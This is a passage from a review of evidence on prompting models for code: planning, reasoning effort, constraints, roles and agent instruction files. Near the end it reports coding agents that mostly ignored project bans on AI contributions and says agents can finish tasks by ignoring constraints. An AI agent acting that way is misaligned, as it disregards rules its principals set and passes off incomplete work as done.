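| Java | Static | 79.0% | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Kotlin | Static | 79.4% | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| Scala | Static | 67.5% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Swift | Static | 59.4% | 71.0% | 69.4% |
| TypeScript | Static | 82.5% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| JavaScript | Dynamic | 82.5% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
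| Perl | Dynamic | 76.9% | 79.8% | 78.1% |
| PHP | Dynamic | 62.9% | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| Python | Dynamic | 63.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% |
| Ruby | Dynamic | 74.8% | 86.7% | 80.8% |

The paper concludes that plans help more in statically typed languages, where self-planning gained 6.8 points, against 5.3 in the others. But this gap is small compared with the differences within each group. Among the statically typed languages, Swift gained 11.7 points and Go lost 2.9.

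The ranking of languages also changed between studies. When Jiang and colleagues tried self-planning with Codex, Go gained 10.1 points and JavaScript only 2.6. Some of the gains may not come from planning. In C#, Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 61.3% with the plain prompt, while the smaller 30B version scored 73.8%. Adding only the step-by-step sentence raised the 480B model's score to 73.8% as well. A problem with the form of the answers to the plain prompt would produce this pattern. The results are therefore a poor basis for choosing a prompt by language.

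### Who writes the plan

In these experiments, the weaker models' gains probably came more from GPT-5 mini's better understanding of the task than from the template. When GPT-5 mini wrote both kinds of plan, the choice of template changed the average score by only about one point, both in Python and across the twelve languages. With the same template, GPT-5 mini's plans led to scores about 7.5 points higher than the fine-tuned 7B model's plans did. The weakest coding models also gained most. Across the twelve languages, self-planning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 15.9 points but lowered GPT-5's by 2.0.

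To measure the effect of the template alone, researchers need the same model to write both the plan and the code. Jiang and colleagues (2023) did this, and also gave plans written by Codex to other models. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Idea First, Code Later*, with 19 models on 83 programming-contest problems. They compared code written without a plan, with the model's own plan, and with an explanation of the solution by the problem's setter or tester.

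| Model writing the code | Experiment | No plan | Own plan | Plan from a better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 (13B) | Jiang and colleagues | 34.0% | 30.1% | 44.9% |
| text-davinci-002 | Jiang and colleagues | 48.1% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | Jiang and colleagues | 55.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Hadhoud and colleagues | 13.3% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Hadhoud and colleagues | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
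| Claude Opus 4 | Hadhoud and colleagues | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hadhoud and colleagues | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | Hadhoud and colleagues | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Average of 19 models | Hadhoud and colleagues | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

The expert's plan helped all 19 models in the contest experiment. Plans the models wrote themselves helped eight, hurt ten and left one unchanged, so the average hardly changed. The clearest exception is DeepSeek-R1, which solved 14 more problems with its own plans. It produces a reasoning trace before the plan and another before the code, so the extra round of reasoning may account for some of the gain. These plans were free-form explanations of an algorithm, so the experiment tests planning in general and not the sequence, branch and loop template.

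Small models have the most trouble writing useful plans. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought in Neural Code Generation*, found that most of 11 models with up to 7 billion parameters couldn't write good ones, even when given examples. But small models could use plans written by another model. CodeT5+ 6B's score on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 42.7% when it was given plans from a 7B model fine-tuned to write them. A small model can therefore write useful plans if it has the right training and the model writing the code is weak enough, although the 7B planning model that Jin and colleagues tried mostly hurt newer models' performance.

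Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, separated the content of a plan from its form. They took the comments that a stronger model had written at the top of its solutions to LiveCodeBench problems, placed them at the start of a weaker model's answers, and had the weaker model continue from there. On problems the stronger model had solved, its comments raised the weaker model's pass@1 by an average of 17.2 points.

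The researchers then had a language model change the algorithm's name or one key step in the correct comments. This removed the gain for all four weaker models. Qwen3-8B scored 53.6% without comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. Comments written for a different problem lowered scores by an average of 20.8 points, but shuffling the lines of correct comments preserved about two-thirds of the gain. The comments seem to work mainly as hints about the solution, and their order matters less.

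The most direct comparison comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose comments raised the scores of the four weaker models by 9.9 to 18.6 points over all problems, including those Gemini had failed. But when Pan and colleagues asked Gemini to begin its own answers with such comments, its score fell from 72.5% to 66.7%. The same request significantly helped only one of 14 models and significantly hurt five. Self-planning, whether in a single answer or in two stages, changed the scores of Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B by between −0.6 and +1.9 points, and none of the changes was significant.

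In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models either to reason before writing code or to write the code first and then explain it. Putting the code first improved performance by 9.86% in relative terms. An explanation written after the code can't guide it, so training on reasoning can help even when the reasoning doesn't serve as a plan. The experiment varied the training rather than the prompt, so it doesn't show whether an already trained model benefits from a planning prompt.

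There is much better evidence for borrowing a plan from a stronger model than for using the template itself. Li and colleagues' 5-point gain from their structure came from a 2023 model. Someone who already has access to the stronger model could also ask it for the code. With GPT-5 mini's plans, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 52.4% on MHPP. Jin and colleagues didn't report GPT-5 mini's own score, but *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* measured it at 55.2%.

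### What to check in a plan

One wrong step can cancel the benefit of an otherwise correct plan, so it is worth reading the plan before requesting the code:

- Compare it with the task in both directions. Every requirement needs a step, and no step should add a condition that the task doesn't contain. An expert who reviewed 22 plans for Hadhoud and colleagues found one serious misreading, in which DeepSeek-R1 had invented a condition that ruled out valid solutions.
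- Check the input and output, including their types. In an example from Li and colleagues, a function should report whether a list contains duplicates. Without the input and output lines, the model wrote a program that printed a message instead of returning true or false.
- Work through a small example by hand. One of the sample plans that Li and colleagues print takes a string and a substring and returns a count. Its loop runs only while the substring is missing from the string. If the substring is there, the loop never starts and the count stays at 0. If it isn't, the loop removes characters until the string is empty and then returns 0. The plan has the right form but gives 0 for every input.
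- Look for boundary cases, such as an empty list or the last index, which models often mishandle even with a usable plan.
- Consider the running time on the largest input allowed. A plan can describe a correct method that is too slow.
- Add any protection the code needs. The plan for `total_size` has the same gap as the earlier one for `read_upload`, so code based on it could reveal the sizes of files outside the folder.

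If the plan is wrong and the user can't correct it, the plain prompt is the safer choice. Code written from a correct plan still needs tests, because even with the expert's explanation, GPT-5 failed 17% of the contest problems and the average model failed 62%.

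## Using models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model plans without being asked, so the user decides only how much it reasons, through a switch or an effort setting. For these models, the common advice to let a model think combines three claims: that reasoning improves code, that more reasoning improves it further, and that the prompt should ask for reasoning. An experiment can support one of these without supporting the others.

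### Switches and effort levels

Qwen3-32B, an open model, has a switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing its weights. Many commercial models have an effort setting instead. OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from `low` to `max`, and users can't turn reasoning off in that model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they can turn it off in the faster GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna by setting the level to `none`. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 always reason, and how much they reason depends on the effort level and the difficulty of the request.

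The number of reasoning tokens a model writes at a given effort level can vary with the task. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's models write less reasoning for simple tasks than for complex ones. Level names also aren't comparable between models, and Anthropic advises people who run benchmarks to match models by observed reasoning length.

Reasoning effort is another setting to fix and record when comparing prompts. Temperature may not be available, because OpenAI tells users of GPT-6 models to remove it from requests unless the effort is `none`. The output limit also matters, and OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer.

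### The same model with reasoning on and off

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, tested whether reasoning helps by running Qwen3-32B on 866 Python tasks, five times with reasoning switched on and five times with it off. Of these tasks, 538 came from HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, the benchmarks with two-part problems. The other 328 came from BugsInPy, a collection of real bugs from 17 open-source projects. For each bug, the model received the faulty code, along with the failing test if available, and had to return a corrected function.

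| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain in points (95% interval) | Runs with p < 0.05 | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 76.5% | 5.4 (2.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 5 | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 69.5% | 1.4 (−0.8 to 3.6) | 0 of 5 | 2,221 |
| BugsInPy | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4.4 | 4 of 5 | 3,469 |

Both conditions use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the gains, although they could explain the gains for the model variants in *WebCompass*. Huang and colleagues also counted an answer as a failure if it ended during the reasoning, so the gains already account for any losses from truncation.

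On HumanEval Pro, reasoning was ahead in all five runs, by an average of about nine of the 164 tasks. Only two of the runs were significant on their own, but the interval for the average gain excludes zero. That interval measures variation between runs on the same tasks, so it is good evidence for a gain on these tasks and weaker evidence for a gain on others. On MBPP Pro, reasoning made no detectable difference. On BugsInPy, it more than doubled the score, but the model still fixed only about 26 of the 328 bugs.

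Yu and colleagues had found the same pattern when they prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has no built-in reasoning, to write a chain of thought. This suggests that the benefit depends more on the tasks than on whether the reasoning comes from training or from the prompt.

Each additional success took roughly 61,000 reasoning tokens on HumanEval Pro, 79,000 on BugsInPy and 159,000 on MBPP Pro, if the gain on MBPP Pro is real. These estimates are the median number of reasoning tokens divided by the gain. All these results come from a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, which may have changed its accuracy and the length of its reasoning.

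Huang and colleagues also labeled the segments of 104 traces from four reasoning models by content. In code generation, the models were planning an implementation in 43.0% of the segments, checking one in 34.3% and interpreting the task in 17.1%. In bug fixing, they were looking for the fault in 46.1% and checking a repair in only 4.8%. The sample left out traces longer than 3,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B's median trace was longer than that on two of the three benchmarks, so the percentages cover only its shorter traces.

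### What half a trace is worth

To find out how much of the reasoning a model needs, Huang and colleagues stored one trace per task from each of the four models. They cut the traces after 25%, 50% or 75% of their length and added what was left to the task description. Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning off, then wrote the program. As a baseline, it also wrote programs from the whole traces. These are the scores for Qwen3-32B's own traces, next to its scores without reasoning from the earlier comparison:

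| Benchmark | No reasoning | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 72.0% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 67.9% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| BugsInPy | 3.5% | 6.8% | 7.7% | 8.7% | 7.7% |

None of the cuts caused a statistically significant loss for any model, and Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often write more than the final program needs. But the scores suggest that cutting a trace in half makes the code slightly less correct. On HumanEval Pro, half a trace preserved only about half of the gain from reasoning. Models scored lower with half traces than with whole ones in ten of the twelve comparisons across four models and three benchmarks. The average loss was 1.7 points on HumanEval Pro, 1.1 on MBPP Pro and 0.9 on BugsInPy.

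The significance tests could hardly have detected losses of this size. With Holm's correction for 180 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/180, or about 0.0003, for any result to be significant. In an exact McNemar test, that requires at least 13 tasks to change, even if they all change in the same direction. On HumanEval Pro, 13 tasks are 7.9 points, more than the entire benefit of reasoning, so the test would probably have found no significant difference even if the researchers had removed the whole trace.

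In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning and then a correct 12-line, 103-token program to find the two closest numbers in a list. Most of that reasoning was not obviously wasted, because only the last 211 tokens, less than 3%, came after the function was finished. Before that, the model used 2,923 tokens to revise code, 1,541 to draft it, 1,496 to choose a method and 1,175 to understand the task.

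Stopping the reasoning at the first complete function isn't reliable either, because that function is sometimes only a draft. On the two code-generation benchmarks, this rule removed 31–46% of the reasoning. It lowered the score for Qwen3-32B's traces on HumanEval Pro from 76.8% to 73.8%, but raised the score for QwQ-32B's traces on MBPP Pro from 67.6% to 68.9%.

Comparing different models doesn't show whether a given model would do better if it reasoned for longer, because the models also differ in training. On HumanEval Pro, the four reasoning models scored between 76.0% and 77.1%, although Qwen3-32B's median reasoning trace was about a third longer than the others'. On MBPP Pro, the model with the longest traces did best and the one with the shortest did worst.

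### Reasoning past a good answer

More reasoning can do harm if a model finds a correct solution and then replaces it. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, argue that this often happens, and they propose a way to stop early:

1. The model writes a full answer, including its reasoning.
2. The researchers cut this text at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
3. The model continues from a cut eight times, and the researchers calculate the share of correct continuations.
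4. If at least six of the eight are correct, the method stops and returns the majority answer. If no cut meets this threshold, it keeps the full answer.

The gap in the title is between letting the model continue and forcing it to answer at once. Wang and Zhu gave Qwen3-32B the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100 and cut its answer off after 10%. When they let the model continue, all eight continuations reached the correct result, −50. When they instead added a phrase demanding the final answer, the model wrote 50.

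On HumanEval, early stopping raised the scores of all four model settings. The last column is calculated from the paper's count of tasks that the model solved in at least one of four full answers:

| Model | One full answer | Early stopping | At least one of four full answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 64.6% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 82.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |
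| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 64.0% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 74.4% | 82.3% | 90.9% |

Wang and Zhu explain the 13.6-point gains as recovery from overthinking, where long reasoning had spoiled programs that were right at first. A fault in the baseline could explain part of the gains. The 32B model scored 18.3 points lower on HumanEval with reasoning on than with it off. Yet with reasoning on, the same model scored 76.5% on the harder HumanEval Pro in experiments by Huang and colleagues. An output limit may have cut off some of the answers in Wang and Zhu's baseline, or the researchers may have failed to extract programs from long ones. Their paper specifies neither a limit nor an extraction rule for HumanEval. In either case, the full answer would have failed for a reason unrelated to overthinking, and a new continuation could still succeed.

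The comparison is also uneven because it sets one full answer against at least eight continuations. As defined, the method counts continuations that pass the tests, so it stops only when most of them are correct and can never turn a success into a failure. Using the tests to choose among four full answers would have scored higher in every row. Early stopping also added 7 to 8 points with reasoning off, so at least some of the benefit probably comes from the extra attempts. Also, neither of the two scores for early stopping with reasoning on corresponds to a whole number of the 164 tasks, which is odd.

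Early stopping also does not show that the rest of the reasoning was unnecessary. On a set of mathematics problems, continuations from the 10% mark averaged 2,276 tokens, while the rest of the original answer averaged 2,163. The model still did most of its reasoning, and did it eight times. A model may also succeed from the 10% mark because it can usually solve the problem from the beginning.

The best evidence that models discard correct answers comes from mathematics. Wang and Zhu examined 29 problems that the 8B model got right only with early stopping, and found that in each full answer the model had reached the correct result and then replaced it. They don't report a similar check for code.

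Reasoning can also continue without making progress. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on filling in missing blocks of code. When a task combined several programs, the models often repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

### Removing and adding steps

In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) used prompts to shorten or lengthen models' reasoning. They tested six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 100 BigCodeBench tasks, 14 of them from the benchmark's Hard subset. The models had to present their reasoning as numbered steps and used 6.3 on average. Because the models wrote these steps to satisfy the prompt, the steps may differ from the models' own reasoning traces.

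For tasks that a model had solved, the researchers reduced the number of steps until the program failed. On ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash often succeeded with 10–40% fewer steps and o3-mini with 10–20% fewer. On hard tasks, most models failed after a cut of only 10%. In one example, the program failed after a cut from seven steps to four removed those for reading the input file and writing the output.

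The example shows how shorter reasoning can lose a requirement, but the results on hard tasks are weak evidence that this is common. The pass rates imply that each model had solved only two to five of the hard tasks. When the reasoning has six steps, a 10% cut removes less than one step. A model that solves a hard task once may fail it on the next run with the same prompt. Xue and colleagues set the starting point of their curves at 100% instead of measuring it with a repeated run, so the curves don't separate these chance failures from the effect of shorter reasoning.

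In the opposite test, the models retried failed tasks with 10–100% more steps. Some attempts succeeded, but the success rate didn't rise steadily with the number of steps. On hard tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate had a single peak at 70% more steps, and o3-mini's had one at 80%. These scattered successes could also be due to chance, since a second attempt may succeed even without more steps.

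### Asking a reasoning model to reason

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against telling a reasoning model to "think step by step". The instruction "may not enhance performance (and can sometimes hinder it)", because the model already reasons internally. OpenAI wrote this advice for models such as o3 and o4-mini, but its later guide for GPT-5.5 still refers readers to it. None of the sample prompts in the GPT-6 guide includes an instruction to reason step by step.

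Anthropic's advice is less absolute. If Claude Sonnet 5 reasons too superficially about a complex problem, Anthropic recommends raising the effort "rather than prompting around it". But for users who need low effort to get quick answers, it suggests adding an instruction to think carefully. It also offers a prompt that makes its models think less often, so wording can help control how much these models reason, alongside the effort setting. When reasoning is off, asking for it isn't redundant, and an older Anthropic guide recommends ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

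OpenAI gives no test results for its advice, and the experiments on code support it only modestly. Adding the step-by-step sentence barely changed GPT-5's average score, and asking DeepSeek-R1 to plan improved its results. A similar instruction harmed one small model, but that model had no built-in reasoning.

A useful test would compare the plain prompt at medium effort, the same prompt with the instruction at medium effort, and the plain prompt at high effort. The tester should record the number of reasoning tokens in each case. If the instruction improves the code only by making the model reason for longer, raising the effort setting may produce the same improvement more predictably. However, OpenAI describes effort as "a tuning knob, not the primary way to recover quality", and recommends stating the task, the constraints and the output format first.

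Asking for a plan also lets users check the approach before the model writes code. They still need a visible plan for this because OpenAI doesn't show its models' raw reasoning, only a summary on request.

### Effort and security

More reasoning could make code safer if the model uses it to consider hostile inputs that the task doesn't mention, but the model could also spend it only on the requested function. Twenty-one graduate students judged 600 cases of reasoning collected by Xue and colleagues and found 44.5% incomplete, most often because the reasoning ignored edge cases, which attacks often rely on.

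OpenAI lists security and code review among the uses for `xhigh` effort, but tells users to use it only if their own tests show a clear benefit. Finding flaws in existing code is a different task from writing code without them, so a benefit for review wouldn't show that high effort makes new code safer.

Earlier experiments don't settle whether reasoning makes code more secure. In *BaxBench*, the reasoning model o1 lost its lead once security was counted, but the comparison was between different models, so reasoning may not explain the result. Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning but ran only functional tests.

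A tester could run the CWEval tasks at low and high reasoning effort with the same plain prompt and compare how often the code is both correct and secure. For the upload function, this would show whether high effort alone is enough for the model to reject file names such as `../../etc/passwd`, or whether the prompt must also mention files outside the folder.

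## Adding constraints, roles and examples

A constraint-based prompt can give the model facts that only the user knows and that more reasoning can't supply, such as the order in which a function should return its results. But people use "constraint" for both requirements for what a program must do and preferences about how its code should look, and the two affect the result differently.

### Details and wishes

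Suppose the website with the upload folder needs a function `newest_uploads(n)` that "returns the n newest files in `/srv/uploads`". A user could add either column of this table to the request:

| Details that settle what the program does | Wishes about how the code looks |
|---|---|
| Return file names, not full paths. | Use camelCase for variables. |
| Put the newest file first. | Keep the function under 20 lines. |
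| Skip subfolders. | Put a comment above every loop. |

The original request leaves three questions open, and each detail answers one of them. If each question has two plausible answers, the request has eight readings, and most programs that follow one reading will fail tests written for another. A model choosing at random would pick the right reading one time in eight, however well it writes code. Each detail halves the number of readings. Real models tend to choose the most common reading, so details matter most when the user wants something unusual.

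The wishes rule out none of the eight readings, because a program with camelCase variables can still return full paths. They do rule out some correct programs, such as one with 25 lines. The model has to satisfy them on top of the task, and a line limit may lead it to drop the code for a boundary case. The same sentence can belong to either column. For example, a limit on running time is a detail if the tests stop slow programs, but a wish if nothing depends on speed.

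*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that asking for comments could make programs more accurate, perhaps because the comments act as written reasoning. Length limits tended to make programs less accurate. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, general requests for quality increased the number of maintainability problems that analyzers found for every model.

### Thirty-two versions of the same request

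The most complete comparison is by Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*. They took 221 Python functions from the CoderEval benchmark and reduced each description to the function's purpose. They then wrote 32 prompts per function, one for every combination of five optional additions, or 7,072 in total. They ran each prompt three times on each of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small 22B.

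| Addition | Effect on correctness | Code smells in GPT-4o's working programs |
|---|---|---|
| Signature (the function's name and parameters) | Significant gain on all three models | More |
| Two input-output examples, one typical and one edge case | Significant gain on GPT-4o and Llama 3 | More |
| List of available packages | Not significant | Fewer |
| Role of a developer who follows best practices | Not significant | Fewer |
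| Request to think step by step | Not significant | Fewer |

The examples that Khojah and colleagues call "few-shot" describe the requested function itself, in the form "If the input is X, then the output is Y", so they are details in the sense used here. They don't show other tasks with finished code.

GPT-4o scored highest with the signature and the examples, at 57.5%, and lowest with the step-by-step request alone, at 47.1%, a difference of about 23 of the 221 functions. All five additions together scored lower than just the signature and the examples. The package list and the step-by-step request scored lowest on their own, but they raised the score slightly when the prompt also had the signature.

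The signature helped because the models often guessed the wrong number or order of parameters without it, so the tests couldn't call the function. Once it was included, the remaining failures were more often programs that ran but returned a wrong result. The researchers also inspected 40 failed functions that had passed with another prompt, and concluded that the examples had helped mostly because the description was unclear about edge cases and formats. Both findings fit the idea that details help by removing ambiguity. They also suggest that the gain will be small when the description is already complete, as it nearly is on HumanEval, where every task includes the signature.

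A misleading detail in a prompt can make the generated code worse. In an early version of the prompts, the package list began with "The function uses the following packages", although some functions didn't use all of them, and the models used the wrong ones. Changing the wording to say that the function "has access to (but does not necessarily use)" the packages reduced the problem.

The results for code smells are harder to interpret. A code smell is a sign of poor style or structure, such as an unused import, and the researchers counted smells only in programs that passed the tests. With the examples, 71% of GPT-4o's working functions had no docstring (a description at the top of the function), compared with 22% when the prompt combined the role, the package list and the step-by-step request. This may be partly because the examples let the model solve harder tasks, whose code has more smells,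 but Khojah and colleagues consider the gap too large for that to be the whole explanation. A missing docstring is also a less serious problem than wrong parameters, because it is easy to add later and doesn't stop the function from working.

### Roles and worked examples

Assigning an expert role has had little effect on correctness. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* compared no role, a generic developer, and a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience on HumanEval+. Averaged over nine combinations of the other settings, the three scores were within 1.7 points of each other for each of the four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. However, the small instruction-tuned Qwen model that Ghoshal and colleagues tested solved more tasks with an expert role.

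A role can also include an implicit instruction. The developer role in Khojah's prompt "follows best practices", and that phrase may be what reduced the code smells. Listing the practices directly would make it easier to check whether the code follows them.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* also warns that harmless additions become harmful in combination. Its main example is GPT-4o mini with an expert role, a request for JSON output and a moderately urgent tone, each of which had seemed neutral or helpful alone. The combined prompt scored 73.2%, 12.2 points below the 85.4% that the paper predicts by adding up the separate effects. But the plain prompt scored 73.8%, solving only one more task out of 164, so the gap mostly reflects gains that didn't add up rather than harm from the combination.

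A weak baseline could explain this. The plain prompt seems to have been only a function header and description, with no request to write anything. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 59.8% with that prompt and at least 77% with any addition. If the additions all fixed the same problem with the form of the answer, using three would help no more than using one.

Worked examples of other tasks have helped somewhat more than roles, with gains of a few points in the two original papers on structured plans. They may be most useful for showing a style that is hard to describe. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) found that models followed an example 58.8% of the time, the third-highest rate among nine types of constraint. Environment requirements (73.6%) and surrounding code (71.3%) ranked higher, and requests about code quality ranked well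 below.

### How compliance falls as requirements add up

If a model meets each of five requirements 80% of the time, and meeting one has no effect on the others, it meets all five in only a third of its programs:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Zheng and colleagues used a stricter measure in their benchmark, RACE. They combined two to five requirements on naming, length, comments, number of functions and efficiency, and counted only programs that were also correct. With five requirements, almost all of the models scored close to zero. The tasks were LeetCode contest problems, which many of these 2024 models couldn't solve even without extra requirements, so the scores don't measure compliance alone.

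Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, separated the two. They added up to five style instructions to BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench tasks and checked each instruction with a fixed rule, such as whether any line exceeds a length limit. In this table, "expected" is the score for one instruction raised to the fifth power, and "measured" is the share of tasks on which the program met all five, whether or not it was correct:

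| Model | BigCodeBench, one instruction | Five, expected | Five, measured | LiveCodeBench, one instruction | Five, expected | Five, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 88.8% | 55.1% | 46.8% | 78.9% | 30.5% | 35.2% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 43.9% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 21.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84.9% | 44.1% | 35.3% | 75.7% | 24.9% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 | 82.9% | 39.1% | 34.4% | 82.2% | 37.5% | 41.0% |
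| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 37.5% | 30.7% | 75.8% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 85.0% | 44.4% | 30.2% | 62.8% | 9.7% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.7% | 36.3% | 25.7% | 66.5% | 13.0% | 17.1% |

Simple multiplication gives a fair estimate, but it is too high for every model on BigCodeBench and too low for every model on LiveCodeBench. The order of the instructions could be one reason for the shortfall on BigCodeBench. Models followed the first instruction in a prompt best and those in the middle worst, so the score for a single instruction overstates how well they follow later ones.

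The chance that a model meets every requirement can be higher or lower than independence predicts. If a model meets each of five requirements on 80% of tasks and its failures all occur on the same tasks, it meets all five on 80% of tasks. If the requirements conflict so that each one fails on a different fifth of the tasks, the model never meets all five. The average can also mislead when one requirement is much harder than the rest. Four requirements at 95% and one at 20% also average 80%, but the chance of meeting all five is 16% if failures are independent.

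Coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code across a whole project, show the first pattern. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave them 358 tasks with about eight constraints each. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1% of the constraints but met all of a task's constraints on only 19.0% of tasks. If failures were independent, the second figure would be about 6%. Failures therefore seem to cluster on certain tasks, although the figure is also higher because some tasks have fewer constraints than others.

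Models often have the most trouble with requirements that go against their defaults. In RACE, CodeLlama and WizardCoder models followed a request for camelCase names less than 30% of the time, since Python code normally uses names like `file_name`. Newer models still have this problem, but to a lesser degree. All 12 models in *Harness-IF* (2026) did worse on rules that opposed their defaults. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 85.9% on all rules and 78.6% on those. The same rules were largely hard across models, so switching models may not fix a rule that keeps being broken.

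Style instructions can also make programs less correct. When Zhong and colleagues gave models five of them, pass@1 fell by an average of about 6% of its original value. On LiveCodeBench, o4-mini lost 9.9 percentage points and Kimi K2 lost 10.4. They report that every model lost correctness, but Claude 4 Opus gained about one point on BigCodeBench when it received all five instructions in one prompt. Constraints may reduce correctness less for agents. In *ANCHOR*, adding constraints raised task completion by an average of 0.7 points across 14 systems, though some systems completed fewer tasks. An agent can run tests and repair its code, but it can also complete the task by ignoring the constraints.

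### Instruction files for coding agents

Many projects now keep instructions for agents in a file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. The file may describe the project, list test commands and set coding rules.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), agents given an AGENTS.md file finished in 130 seconds on average instead of 163 and wrote 20% fewer output tokens. The median time fell by 29%, so a few unusually slow runs can't explain the difference. Repository files also seem to be a good place for lasting rules. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), agents followed constraints from these files more consistently over many turns than constraints from the user's messages.

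Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found a higher cost and no clear gain in correctness. They tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 from projects whose developers had written an instruction file:

| Comparison | Change in tasks solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written file against no file, SWE-bench | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| Model-written file against no file, developers' projects | −2% | 0.37 |
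| Developer-written file against no file | +2.4% | 0.21 |

Developer-written files did better than model-written ones (p = 0.038), but the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the four comparisons. Model-written files raised the cost by 20–23%, and developer-written ones by up to 19%.

The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Project overviews, which model providers recommend, didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner.

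The conflicting findings on cost may come from differences in what the files contained. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on real changes to three projects. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished in 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. This result comes from only five tasks, and GPT-5.5 showed no such saving, but it shows how one fact can save an agent work. A general instruction to test thoroughly would add work.

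Correctness hardly changed in Khatri's experiment. Claude scored 53.3% without the file and 55.6% with it, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the test would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. Inspecting the near misses was more informative, and showed that the agents had usually made a design or coding mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented.

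Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from an instruction file alone. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, such as function descriptions and test examples. Including all five made the file longer but didn't reliably improve the code. With GPT-5.4, steps for rebuilding the library led to the most complete successes. Gemma 4 never passed all the tests, but function descriptions led to its most partial successes. Agents can normally read the existing code, so this is an unusual use of instruction files.

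A rule also has no effect if the agent never reads it. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents opened the project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs when nobody pointed them to it. Reminders made most agents more likely to disclose that an AI had written the code. But when a project banned AI contributions altogether and the prompt quoted the ban, only GPT-5.5 ever refused the task, and it did so 10% of the time.

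### Which constraints to keep

The evidence favors a short prompt with complete details. One way to arrive at it is this:

1. Write down the function's signature, its return value and its behavior on errors. Add one typical input-output example and one edge case.
2. For every other line, imagine a program that ignores it. If the program would give someone a wrong result, the line is a detail and should stay. Requirements about hostile input pass this test too.
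3. Move wishes that a tool can enforce, such as line length or import order, out of the prompt and run the tool on the finished code.
4. Check that every remaining line is true and that no two conflict. If two could conflict, say which one takes priority. Put the most important requirement first, especially if it goes against common practice.
5. Run the prompt with and without each doubtful line on the same tasks, and count the programs that are both correct and compliant. Then test the final prompt as a whole, since separate gains may not add up.
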